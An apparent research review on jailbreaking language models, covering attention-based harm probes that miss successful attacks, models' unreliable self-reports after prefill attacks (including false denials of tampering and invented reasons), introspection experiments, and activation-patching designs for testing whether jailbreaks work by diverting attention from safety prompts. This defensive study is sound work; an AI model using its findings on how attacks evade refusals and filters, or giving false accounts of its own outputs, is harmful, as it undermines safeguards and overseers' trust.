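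Active Attention Probing measures attention at a fixed place. An attention score usually depends on the words in the prompt, so adding a jailbreak changes both the text and where attention is measured. To avoid this, the researchers inserted three learned vectors, which act like extra tokens, near the start of the input. A classifier computed a harm score from the last token's attention to these vectors in 20 heads. The researchers removed the vectors before generating the replies that they judged.

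AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so an uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROC was 0.936 for plain requests and fell to 0.803 inside adversarial contexts. The model's activations therefore still distinguished harmful from harmless requests in most cases, though less reliably. Harmful and harmless requests had the same kinds of context, so the style of the added text can't explain the difference in their scores.

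The adversarial contexts raised the number of harmful replies from 5 to 27 out of 100. Luo and colleagues then tested whether the harm score could predict which attacks would succeed. Successful attacks tended to have lower scores than failed ones. In a random pair of one successful and one failed attack, the successful one had the higher score only 22% of the time.

A filter based on such a score, with its threshold set to block about 5% of harmless prompts, stopped 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed anyway but only 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded. It reduced harm a little, but a test of how well it separates harmful from harmless prompts would have made it look much more useful.

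The reversal is less surprising if a strong harm signal makes a model refuse. Attacks would then succeed mainly when the signal is weak, so successful attacks would score lower than failed ones. If so, the result partly supports the idea that jailbroken models fail to register the harm.

But some requests may be milder than others, which would make them both score lower and get past the model more easily. The reversal also appeared for plain harmful requests, although only five of those succeeded. Luo and colleagues adjusted for each request's score without the adversarial context and still found that lower scores went with success, so mildness is probably not the whole explanation. The size of the drop in score (AUROC 0.421, close to chance) predicted success much less well than the score that remained. This gives little support to the idea that attacks succeed because they weaken the signal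 more than other attacks do.

Dilution doesn't explain the reversal either. The adversarial contexts reduced average attention to the 13 tokens of the system region from 0.383 to 0.225. When the researchers divided attention on the vectors they inserted by attention on that region, the ratio was still lower for successful attacks than for failed ones. The drop in attention to the region doesn't measure lost attention to a safety prompt, because 13 tokens leave little room for safety instructions.

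The strength of the reversal varied by attack and model. In further tests on the same model, it was clear for GCG and AutoDAN (0.19 and 0.20), but results for PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking were close to chance (both 0.48). Results were also close to chance for Mistral, which complied with 68% of the harmful requests even without an adversarial context.

All of these comparisons depend on labels of which attacks succeeded, and judges can disagree widely about those labels. Llama Guard 3 counted 52% of the PAIR attacks as successful, while a Qwen3 judge counted only 7%. The reversal in the main experiment was the same under both judges, but the Qwen3 judge's labels left only 14 successes to compare. Nguyen and colleagues also found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

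Classifiers can predict from a model's activations whether a jailbreak will succeed if they are trained on outcomes. Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same attention measurements, with the outcomes as labels, and reached an AUROC of 0.930. It fell to 0.875 on an unseen kind of adversarial context and to 0.725 on WildJailbreak. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) reports that probes trained to predict success were more than 80% accurate in three models and at least 70% accurate in two others when the test attacks came from the same classes as the training attacks. According to Luo and colleagues, such probes can do worse than chance on new classes. The probes may be learning which contexts work on a given model more than any general sign that the model is about to comply.

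Comparing the 27 successful jailbreaks with harmless requests in the same contexts would be the most useful test of whether harm recognition survives. The overall AUROC of 0.803 can't show this because it averages over successful and failed attacks. If every failed attack had scored above every harmless request, the AUROC for the successes alone could have been as low as 0.27, meaning they tended to score as less harmful than harmless requests.

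The filter results suggest that this extreme case is unlikely. Of the successful jailbreaks, 14.8% crossed the threshold, compared with 5.7% of harmless prompts, so at least a few still looked harmful. This evidence is weak because only four jailbreaks crossed the threshold, but Luo and colleagues already have the scores needed for the full comparison.

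## What jailbroken models report about themselves

Researchers find signs of harm recognition by reading a model's activations, but asking the model is much easier. When asked after a jailbreak whether they meant what they wrote, many models apologise or blame a failure of their safety protocols. A model could produce such answers just by rereading its own reply, so they don't necessarily show what happened inside it.

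### Introspection and inference

When a user asks about an earlier reply, the model's input still contains the whole conversation. If the reply gives instructions for a crime, the model can infer from the text that something went wrong, as could anyone else who read the transcript. To count as introspection, a self-report must depend causally on the internal state it describes, not only on the visible text.

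Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a model's description of its internal state to count as introspection. The description must be accurate, and it must change if the state changes. The state must influence the description internally, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact about its own state before putting it into words, though Lindsey claims only indirect evidence for this condition. Lindsey gives the example of a jailbroken model that notices its own unusual replies, which fails the third condition because the model is relying on text it has already written.

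An experiment can separate introspection from inference from the text by changing a model's internal state while keeping the text the same. Researchers can also show the transcript to a different model. If that model judges the reply equally well, the original model's answer need not depend on special access to its own internal state.

### Ten models and their prefilled replies

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) is the largest study of self-reports after an attack. The researchers gave 1,085 harmful requests from four safety benchmarks to ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model replied once naturally and once after a prefill that committed it to complying. The researchers then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

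A classifier sorted the answers into those that accepted the earlier reply as intended and those that disowned it. The recognition gap is the difference between the two acceptance rates:

$$\text{recognition gap} = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{natural reply}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{prefilled reply})$$

The table covers the requests where the prefill changed how a safety classifier labeled the reply (119 to 492 per model). Gaps are in percentage points.

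| Model | Acceptance, natural replies | Acceptance, prefilled replies | Recognition gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.5% | 6.6% | 7.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2% | 8.9% | 34.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.4% | 23.4% | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.2% | 5.9% | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.2% | 13.0% | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.8% | 12.7% | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.0% | 50.4% | 33.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.9% | 77.1% | −9.2 |
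| Gemma-3-12B | 41.2% | 27.3% | 14.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.1% | 28.0% | 17.1 |

On average, the models accepted 25.3% of their prefilled replies as intended, but they also accepted only about 48% of their natural replies. Llama-3.2-3B accepted just 6.6% of its prefilled replies, but it disowned nearly everything, and was only 1.1 times as likely to disown a prefilled reply as a natural one. Qwen3-14B was 6.6 times as likely, so its disavowals were much more informative about whether a reply had been prefilled.

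Larger models weren't consistently better. Llama-3.3-70B had a much smaller gap than the 8B model, and Qwen3-32B a smaller one than Qwen3-14B.

Nguyen and colleagues treat disavowing a prefilled reply as the correct answer, but this is also debatable. Someone else wrote only the opening of the reply, and the model wrote the rest in the usual way, so a model that accepted the reply as its own would be right about most of the text.

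Some of the answers counted as acceptance hardly admitted intent either. When the researchers sorted these answers by style, 62.5% of the Qwen models' answers restated ethical principles, and 54.7% of the Gemma models' answers apologised for the wording. Plain statements that the reply was intentional made up 10.6% for Qwen, 3.3% for Llama and none for Gemma. These percentages cover all requests, including those where the model stayed safe despite the prefill, so some of the ethical statements may have been accurate. Still, the 25.3% probably overstates how often a model knowingly stood by harmful text.

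### Harmful text and foreign text

Natural and prefilled replies differ both in who wrote the opening and in how harmful they are. So a model that denied writing any harmful reply would show a large recognition gap even if it did not detect the prefill.

To separate the two, Nguyen and colleagues began some replies with harmless text on an unrelated topic, such as photosynthesis, of the same length as the adversarial prefill. They tested five models on essentially the full set of requests:

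| Model | Acceptance, natural | Acceptance, adversarial prefill | Acceptance, harmless prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.2% | 28.5% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 40.6% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.9% | 42.1% | 84.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.5% | 27.4% | 21.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.5% | 35.4% | 14.2% |

The two Qwen models accepted the harmless foreign text as often as their own replies. Qwen3-14B's gap, the largest in the study, therefore seems to come from judging the content, which doesn't require introspection.

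The Gemma models disowned the harmless prefill even more often than the adversarial one, so the prefill's harmfulness can't explain their answers. But the harmless prefill, a passage about photosynthesis, was an odd reply to a request for help with a crime, and anyone reading the transcript would notice. Showing the same transcripts to another model would test whether the Gemma models judge their own replies any better than another model does.

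### Removing the refusal direction

Nguyen and colleagues then removed the refusal direction from six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The recognition gap shrank to within six points of zero in all six. In Llama-3.1-8B and the two smaller of the three Qwen models, the gap shrank mainly because acceptance of prefilled replies rose by about 32 points over the full set of requests.

The simplest explanation is that apologising for harmful text is a kind of refusal, so a model that can no longer refuse may also stop apologising, whatever it detects about the earlier reply. The edited models also comply more often without a prefill, so their natural replies may have been about as harmful as their prefilled ones, and their answers would then have less difference to reflect. Giving the edited models transcripts from the unedited ones would avoid this second problem.

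A control with random directions also weakens the result. Over the full set of requests, removing a random direction reduced Llama-3.1-8B's gap from 27.6 points to an average of 10.9, and Qwen3-8B's from 22.1 to 5.1. In Qwen3-14B, removing a random direction closed the gap about as completely as removing the refusal direction did. Gemma-3-27B was the only model whose gap remained intact.

This is surprising, because a random direction is one of thousands and removing it barely changed the models' MMLU scores. Answers about intention seem easy to disturb. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction is enough to account for the gap but is not its only source. That conclusion is fair, but the evidence that the refusal direction plays a specific role is much stronger in Gemma-3-27B than in Qwen3-14B.

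### Answers that depend on the question

If a model can access a record of who wrote its reply, it should be able to use that record no matter how the user phrases the question. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by changing the question to "Did anyone tamper with your response?"

The three larger Qwen models denied tampering almost every time, with or without a prefill. Qwen3-14B disowned 87% of its prefilled replies when asked about intention, yet said nobody had interfered when asked about tampering. That denial was wrong, though it doesn't strictly contradict the first answer, since a reply can be accidental without outside interference. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B did better, with denial rates 24.1 and 26.6 percentage points lower after a prefill than without one.

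A system prompt that described the assistant as gullible, insecure and eager to please, but did not mention authorship or tampering, also changed Qwen3-14B's recognition gap across all requests from 41.8 points to −2.9. The Qwen models still denied tampering at least 99.9% of the time, although the prompt instructed them to assume they might be mistaken.

Models' explanations for disowning a reply varied by developer. In about half of their disavowals, Llama models cited a policy, while Qwen models said only that the reply was unintended. Gemma models blamed a failure of safety protocols in 53.1% of their disavowals, compared with only 0.2% for Llama models, although both families faced the same class of attack. Different things may have gone wrong inside the two families' models, or each family may simply have learned its own way of apologising.

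### Training models to give better self-reports

Nguyen and colleagues also used three methods to train nine of the models to accept natural replies and disown prefilled ones, then tested them on a benchmark not used in training. All three methods widened the recognition gap in every model with at least 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap rose from 20.7 points to between 63.0 and 67.0.

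Most of this improvement came from the natural replies. Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance of them rose from 39.9% to between 71% and 80%, while its acceptance of prefilled replies, already low at 19.2%, fell by less. The training also did not carry over to the tampering question, so the models had apparently learned how to answer only one question. Llama-3.1-8B's gap on the tampering question was 12.7 points before training and at most 5.3 afterwards.

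The same training made most models more vulnerable to the prefill itself. Attack success rose most in Gemma-3-27B, by 28.6 points. Llama-3.1-8B seemed to be an exception, with small falls under all three methods, but these became small rises when a larger safety classifier judged the replies. With that classifier, attack success rose in every combination of model and method except one, where it fell by 0.9 points.

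The researchers suggest this happened because a model uses the same weights to continue a prefill and to answer questions about it later, so training on the answers also changes the continuation. They didn't test this explanation. Training on the same transcripts with an unrelated final question would show whether the effect depends on the self-reports or whether any training on harmful transcripts produces it.

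### Planting a concept before the reply

Lindsey's experiments at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, come closer to testing introspection because they change the model's activations while keeping the visible text the same.

The model reads an ordinary sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and has to name the word that comes to mind. The researcher prefills an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. In the next turn, the user asks whether the model meant to say that, a question Nguyen and colleagues later borrowed. Models usually apologise and call the word an accident.

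Lindsey then ran the same conversation with a vector for "bread" added to the model's activations while it read the sentence. To make the vector, he recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average activations for other words. With this vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted "bread" as its own choice and made up a reason for it.

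Planting an unrelated concept controlled for the effects of disturbing the model in general. Planting "bread" after the prefilled word, while the model read the question about it, did not reduce apologies the way planting it before the word did. This suggests that the model checks the word against earlier activations.

Lindsey tested nine Claude models on 50 pairs of sentences and words. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest drops in apologies, and many of the others showed smaller ones. He reports the sizes of the drops in charts, not in the text. He compared the models using the best layer and strength for each, which probably makes the effects look somewhat larger than they would in a fresh test.

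These results are good evidence that self-reports can depend on internal states, but it is less certain what the planted concept does. It may act like a plan to say "bread", or it may make the sentence seem related to bread, so that the word looks like a reasonable answer. The model could usually still copy out the sentence, so the concept hadn't replaced the text, but it may have changed the sentence's usual associations.

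The experiment also shows that a self-report can depend on an internal state and still be false. The model falsely reported choosing the word "bread" because the experimenters had altered the activations it relied on.

Lindsey speculates that the model does this check with "concordance heads", attention heads whose query would represent the word that appeared and whose key would represent the word the model had been about to produce. A poor match would lead to an apology. He didn't test this mechanism, and even if it exists, it would compare the word that appeared with the planned one, not measure attention to a safety prompt.

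### Replications and criticism

Several groups have used open models to repeat another of Lindsey's experiments, in which the researcher tells the model that a "thought" may have been injected into its activations and asks whether it detects one. In Lindsey's original experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

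*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found a similar ability in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B. The base version of Gemma reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected, so the ability to tell the difference came from later training. The study traced detection mainly to the feed-forward parts of later layers, where certain features make the model answer "no" unless signs of a disturbance suppress them.

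Removing the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B here raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports from 0% to 7.3%. In the prefill study, by contrast, Nguyen and colleagues found that the same model nearly lost its ability to tell prefilled replies from natural ones after they removed a refusal direction.

A likely reason is that refusal training affects the two answers differently. It teaches a model to deny having thoughts, even when it has detected an injected one, and to apologise for harmful text, which looks like recognising that the text was prefilled. So a change in what the model reports doesn't have to mean a change in what it can detect.

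In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test in large open models and found that the models could often detect an injection without being able to identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". A model may therefore correctly report that something unusual happened but make up the details.

The wording around the question also matters in this task. *Latent Introspection* (2026) replicated the effect in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, injecting the concept only during the first turn of the conversation. Adding a document about introspection to the prompt helped the Qwen model but reduced a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

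All of this concerns injected thoughts. The test with the planted word is closer to the question about jailbreaks, but nobody seems to have independently replicated it, and outsiders can't repeat it on Claude models because they have no access to the activations.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) provide newer behavioural evidence on prefills in Claude models in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. To avoid harmful content, they asked the model about trivial preferences, such as whether it preferred indie games or blockbusters. They inserted text that argued against its usual choice and later asked whether any of the earlier text was foreign. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged an untouched conversation. With the strongest prompting they measured, it detected 95% of insertions into its visible reasoning.

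A model could also return to its usual choice without reporting anything. Opus 4.5 did this in 28% of cases when the inserted text was a complete earlier answer. Across models, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (0.08). The style of the inserted text mainly affected whether a model flagged it, and the preference expressed in the text mainly affected whether the model went along with it.

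Some of this detection was plainly inference. In one test, the evaluation software had left hidden formatting tags in messages written by another model. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a reason for disowning the messages, and removing them changed the results. Wang and colleagues note that their experiments don't identify a mechanism. Opus 4.5 also disowned 88% of prefilled histories of misbehaviour, but this test didn't measure how often it disowned misbehaviour it had produced itself.

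### The missing measurement

A prefill is also a poor substitute for a jailbreak in the user's message, because someone else wrote part of the reply. After role-play or an adversarial suffix, the model writes the whole reply itself, so its plans and its output should agree. If models detect prefills by comparing the two, they should find no mismatch after an ordinary jailbreak and should accept the harmful reply more often. Comparing equally harmful replies from both kinds of attack would test this.

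Some studies have collected models' self-reports and others have measured attention, but none appears to have measured both self-reports and attention to a safety prompt in the same runs. Without both measurements, a model's confession or denial can't show what it attended to.

One reason is that a model discards its attention weights once it has used them. Some trace of the safety prompt may remain in the activations available at later tokens, but a weak trace wouldn't necessarily mean that attention to the prompt had been low.

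Asking a jailbroken model whether it followed its safety instructions also directs its attention to those instructions. The model may then quote them perfectly and report that it broke them, even if it hardly attended to them while writing its original reply. It could give the same report if it had attended to them closely and complied with the jailbreak request anyway.

A denial is no more informative, because it may be the model's default answer. The Qwen models' denials of tampering were equally common whether or not somebody had tampered. For a report to be evidence of low attention, it must be more likely when attention was low than when it was high, given the same visible text:

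$$\frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{low attention, same text})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{high attention, same text})} > 1$$

Nobody has estimated either probability. Researchers could do so by fixing the text of a jailbreak and of the harmful reply, then raising attention to the safety prompt in some runs and lowering it in others while the model processes the reply. They would return attention to normal before asking the question. Since the transcripts would be identical, any consistent difference in the answers would have to come from the model's internal state. If the answers stayed the same, researchers could not use the model's confessions and denials to infer how much it had attended to the safety prompt.

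## How to test whether lost attention causes jailbreaks

If a jailbreak succeeds because the model attends less to its safety prompt, restoring that attention should make the model refuse again, even with the jailbreak still in the prompt. Conversely, imposing the jailbreak's attention pattern on a run without a jailbreak should make the model comply. Both experiments change attention but not the text, so a difference in wording can't explain the result.

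Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that these two directions test different things. Restoring a component shows whether it is sufficient to bring a behaviour back, while disrupting it shows whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and neither result implies the other.

A model might refuse when either its safety prompt or its refusal training pushes it to. If a jailbreak disables both, restoring attention to the safety prompt would bring refusals back. Removing that attention on a harmful request without the jailbreak would change nothing, because training would still produce a refusal. If the model instead needs both to refuse, removing attention would end refusals, but restoring it during the jailbreak would not be enough to bring them back. In either case, a researcher who ran only one of the experiments could miss a real cause. Self-repair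 could also hide the effect of removing attention.

### Patching attention from another run

Both experiments use activation patching, which *PatchLens* (2026) describes as setting an internal value to what it would have been under a different input. In its example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If inserting an activation from a run about the Eiffel Tower shifts the answer towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark.

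To patch attention, the researcher needs a reference run to copy from. The reference can keep the same safety prompt and request but replace the adversarial context with harmless text of the same length, so that its tokens line up with those of the jailbreak. This works better than using the bare harmful request, which is too short to line up.

The researcher must then decide how much to copy. Take a head that splits its attention between the safety prompt and the added text. In the reference run the split is 0.4 to 0.6, and in the jailbroken run it is 0.1 to 0.9. Say the safety prompt pushes towards refusal by 10 per unit of attention, the harmless text by 0 and the adversarial context by −5. The push in the reference run is 4, and these are the results of patching the jailbroken run:

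| Copied from the reference run | Calculation | Push towards refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 | −3.5 |
| The safety prompt's weight only | 0.4 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 | −0.5 |
| All attention weights | 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 | 1 |
| The head's whole output | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 | 4 |

Copying the head's whole output changes both the values the head reads and where it attends, so a return to refusal wouldn't show that attention was responsible. Copying all the attention weights keeps the values fixed, but it also takes attention away from the adversarial context. Of the three, only patching the safety prompt's weight isolates lost attention, and here it recovers 3 of the 7.5 points the head lost. But the weights then add up to 1.3, which never happens in normal use.

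The same choice comes up between layers, because restoring attention in an early layer changes the vectors that heads read in later layers. If the researcher lets those vectors change, the experiment measures the full effect of the restored attention, including information that the template tokens pick up early and pass on. If the researcher holds them at their values from the jailbroken run, the experiment measures only each head's direct contribution. A large difference between the two results would mean that the safety prompt acts mainly through intermediate tokens.

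*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* reports the closest existing experiment. It used 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request. In every layer, the study copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. This is consistent with the study's knockout result, but copying whole outputs can't separate the effect of lost attention to the request from the effect of what the suffix added. The study also did not test a safety prompt.

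### Mediation in a worked example

Mediation is the part of a cause's effect that passes through a given intermediate variable. Here the cause is the jailbreak, the outcome is refusal, and the proposed mediator is attention to the safety prompt. If $R_{clean}$ is the refusal rate in the reference run, $R_{jail}$ the rate under the jailbreak, and $R_{restored}$ the rate under the jailbreak with attention restored, then

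$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{R_{restored} - R_{jail}}{R_{clean} - R_{jail}}$$

In a hypothetical example, a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in the reference run and 30% under a jailbreak, a loss of 65 percentage points. If restoring attention raises refusals to 40%, it recovers 10 of the 65 points, or about 15%, and lost attention would be a minor part of how the jailbreak works. If refusals rise to 85%, it recovers 55 of the 65 points, or about 85%, and the attention account would have strong support.

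If either the safety prompt or refusal training is enough on its own to produce a refusal, restoring the influence of either one could recover the full 65 points. A recovery of 85% therefore wouldn't limit other explanations to the remaining 15%.

With 200 requests, the smaller result would be hard to distinguish from no effect. A 30% refusal rate is 60 refusals out of 200. Srivastava and Panda report the same fraction for their flips on Llama-3-8B, with an exact 95% interval of 23.8% to 36.7%. The interval for 40% is roughly 33% to 47%. If the researcher used separate sets of 200 requests with and without the restoration, the 95% interval for the 10-point gain would be about 0.7 to 19.3 points, or 1% to 30% of the jailbreak's effect. The larger result is much easier to establish, with an interval of about 72% to 97% of the effect.

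A paired comparison, which runs the same 200 requests both ways, does better because it removes the differences between easy and hard requests. Only the requests whose outcome changes matter. If $b$ requests switch to refusal and $c$ switch to compliance, the standard error of the gain is

$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

With 24 switches to refusal and 4 to compliance, the gain is still 10 points, but the interval narrows to between 5 and 15 points, or about 8% to 23% of the effect. These intervals treat the 65-point effect as exact. Resampling the requests and recalculating the fraction each time would account for its uncertainty too. Averaging several replies per request would reduce the switches caused by random sampling.

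The share recovered also depends on the scale. In log-odds instead of percentage points, the shares for the two invented results are about 12% and 68%. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component adding 2 to a token's raw output score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They recommend also reporting a continuous measure, such as the difference between the raw scores of two possible next words, which for refusal could be "Sorry" and "Sure".

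On this measure, a patch that simply damages a jailbroken model will look like a partial return to refusal. The model starts with a high score for agreement, and the damage pulls its scores for agreement and refusal together. Someone still has to read the replies to check whether the model is refusing or just damaged.

### Controls

A rise in refusals could have causes that have nothing to do with the safety prompt. The controls below cover the main ones.

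| Control | How to read the result |
|---|---|
| Harmless added text with the same length and the same pull on attention | If the model keeps refusing, losing this much attention isn't enough for a jailbreak. |
| A system prompt of the same length without safety content | If boosting attention to it brings refusals back too, the safety instructions aren't the reason. |
| No system prompt | This shows how far refusal depends on the safety prompt at all. |
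| The same change in random heads | If it works equally well, the chosen heads have no special role. |
| Attention copied from another successful jailbreak | Refusals should stay low, and any rise measures the disturbance caused by patching. |
| Failed attempts matched to successful ones | If attention to the safety prompt is the same in both, it can't explain which attempts succeed. |
| Off-topic and incoherent replies counted apart from refusals | Restored attention should turn harmful answers into refusals, not into nonsense. |
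| Harmless requests | If the model refuses these more often too, the change strengthens refusal in general. |

Researchers can easily write harmless text as long as a jailbreak, but it is harder to make that text draw as much attention. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* compared GCG's suffixes with random words, pointless but readable text, formatting instructions, forceful requests for a harmless opening such as a greeting, and a hand-written jailbreak. GCG's suffixes dominated the last template token more than 1.5 times as strongly as the others, so ordinary text is unlikely to match them. Researchers can make up the difference by adding a constant to the harmless text's raw attention scores and raising it until the safety prompt's share of attention falls as far as it does under the jailbreak. This control would be valuable even without patching, because it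 takes attention away from the safety prompt without adding anything that favours compliance.

Deleting the system prompt is also a useful test under the jailbreak. If the jailbreak has cut the model off from its safety instructions, deleting them should not lower the refusal rate any further, so it would stay near 30% in the worked example. If it fell to 10%, the jailbroken model must still have been using the prompt. Anyone who can set the system prompt could run this test without access to the model's internals.

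The test also needs a model that relies on its safety prompt. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that Mistral-7B v0.1 would be suitable but Llama-2-Chat would not, because it hardly needs the prompt to refuse plain harmful requests.

Researchers should compare successful and failed attempts that have the same request, class of attack, length and, for attacks that search, number of steps. Matching the number of steps removes the shared trend behind AttnGCG's curves. Researchers should also keep every request in the sample, because if they keep only those where the attack succeeded, the success rate can only fall.

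An instruction can fail without losing attention. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a particular word. When the model was most strongly inclined to say the word, "Do not" received an average attention weight of 0.006 whether the instruction failed or held. The forbidden word received 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. The study averaged over heads, so a few important heads could still have differed, and avoiding a word is very different from refusing a harmful request. But the result shows why a study has to compare attention in successful and failed jailbreaks before concluding that lost attention causes them.

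### Choosing heads, ablations and attacks

Researchers should choose the heads on one set of requests and test them on another. In a model with 1,024 heads, about 51 will pass a 5% significance test by chance, and these will look less important on new requests. Researchers should also choose heads by their effect on refusal, because the Safety Attention Score does not measure that effect.

Different ablation methods can give different results. Zeroing a head's output, replacing it with an average, and replacing it with the output from another prompt all remove information, but they give later layers different inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer to swap in values from another prompt because this lets the researcher control what changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of corruption method and metric could change which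 components appeared to matter. Its experiments covered models of up to 6 billion parameters and only tested restoring clean activations in a corrupted run. A claim about refusal heads should hold under at least two or three kinds of ablation.

The final test should include a class of attack that was not used to choose the heads or set the strength of the intervention. GCG and DeepInception had very different effects on the refusal head that He and colleagues studied. An intervention tuned on one may do nothing against the other, and averaging the results for both attacks would hide that failure.

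### Comparing the attention measures

The studies that reported lost attention measured different things:

| Study | Layers and heads | Attention from | Attention to | Sum or average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Last layer | The reply | System prompt, request, added string | Average per token |
| Hu and colleagues | Every head in every layer, summarised by the median | First output token | Harmful request | Sum, divided by the sum without the jailbreak |
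| Pu and colleagues | Average over all | The reply | Verbs and nouns | Average per word |
| Lin and colleagues | Average over all | The final answer, except its first token | Harmful words in the prompt or reasoning | Sum, divided by attention to the whole prompt or reasoning |
| Srivastava and Panda | Each head separately | The reply | System prompt | Sum |
| *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* | Each layer, often averaged over the upper half | Last template token | Suffix or request | Sum of weighted vectors |

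These choices can decide the result. If one head's attention to the safety prompt falls from 0.5 to zero, the average over 1,024 heads falls by only 0.0005, even if that head alone controls refusal. Attention measured over the reply also partly reflects whether the model refused. Measuring at the last template token avoids this problem.

None of the studies in the table measured attention to a safety prompt at that position. A new study should report what share of each head's attention at that position goes to the safety prompt, excluding the attention sink, so that other researchers can calculate the averages they need.

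### The debate over attention as explanation

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), the best-known reply to Jain and Wallace, is directly relevant to experiments that change attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that attention correlates poorly with other measures of importance, but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the parts of the model that learned to compute them, and searched for new weights separately for each example. With around 179 words in a film review and a single yes-or-no prediction, some other set of weights will almost always give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can provide "an explanation" without being the only one.

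Two tests from "Attention is not not Explanation" carry over to safety prompts. The first replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones and retrains the classifiers. On two news-sorting tasks, accuracy (measured by F1, where 1 is perfect) hardly changed, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. The paper concludes that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". In the same way, attention to a safety prompt can't explain the refusals of a model that refuses just as often without the prompt.

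They also trained the same classifier from eight random starting points and found that on one medical task the attention weights varied widely, even without any attempt to change them. For jailbreaks, the comparable baseline is the variation in the safety prompt's share of attention across harmful requests that the model refuses. A drop within that range would not be unusual.

In a further test, they gave the weights to a simpler model that looked at each word separately. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.753 with the original classifier's weights, compared with 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights trained to differ from the originals. On the anaemia task, the weights trained to differ did as well as the originals (0.932 and 0.931). Learned attention therefore often, but not always, contains useful information about which words matter.

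These classifiers had one attention layer on top of an older kind of network, so the results are little direct evidence about a chat model with hundreds of heads. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) review the later work in *Is Attention Explanation?* and find that whether attention explains a model's output depends on the task. Attention seems to explain more in tasks about grammar than in classifying single texts. They note that few studies in the debate examined models with many heads.

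Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of each weighted vector instead of the attention weight. This makes the most difference for tokens like attention sinks. In BERT, the rank correlation between a token's weight and its vector's length was −0.69 for the tokens that separate passages, but −0.06 for most other tokens. In a translation model, the proposed measure also matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights did.

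Length ignores direction, though, and two long vectors can cancel each other. The dominance score in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* deals with this by projecting each text's contribution onto the total:

$$D_T = \frac{y_T \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

Here $y_T$ is the sum of the weighted vectors from text $T$, and $y$ is the sum from all tokens. If the safety prompt contributes 3 and the adversarial context −1 along the same line, the total is 2, and their scores are 1.5 and −0.5. The scores always add up to 1. These scores describe what attention adds to a token better than raw attention shares do, but only an intervention can show whether later layers use what the head added.

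### Standards for causal claims

Recent papers on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, argue that researchers should match their claims more closely to their evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its main example and distinguishes three levels of claim. Finding that activations predict refusal shows only an association. If changing the activations affects refusal, that shows an effect on the tested prompts, but not that the activations are the mechanism of refusal or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks. The most demanding claim is that a particular jailbroken prompt would have led to refusal if the activations had been different.

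Most of the attention studies support the weakest of these claims but state a stronger one, which isn't unusual. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them and found that roughly half could be read as going beyond the evidence. The count depends on how the annotators interpreted verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so it shows that the field uses causal language loosely but doesn't mean that half the findings are wrong.

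Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want papers to list the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one, and explain what would follow if it failed. They name three assumptions for activation patching: the patched components cover all the relevant paths, the patch doesn't activate paths that are normally dormant, and the outcome measure captures the behaviour of interest. In a test of lost attention, the first assumption would fail if the safety prompt also acted through unpatched heads. The third would fail if keyword matching counted nonsense as compliance.

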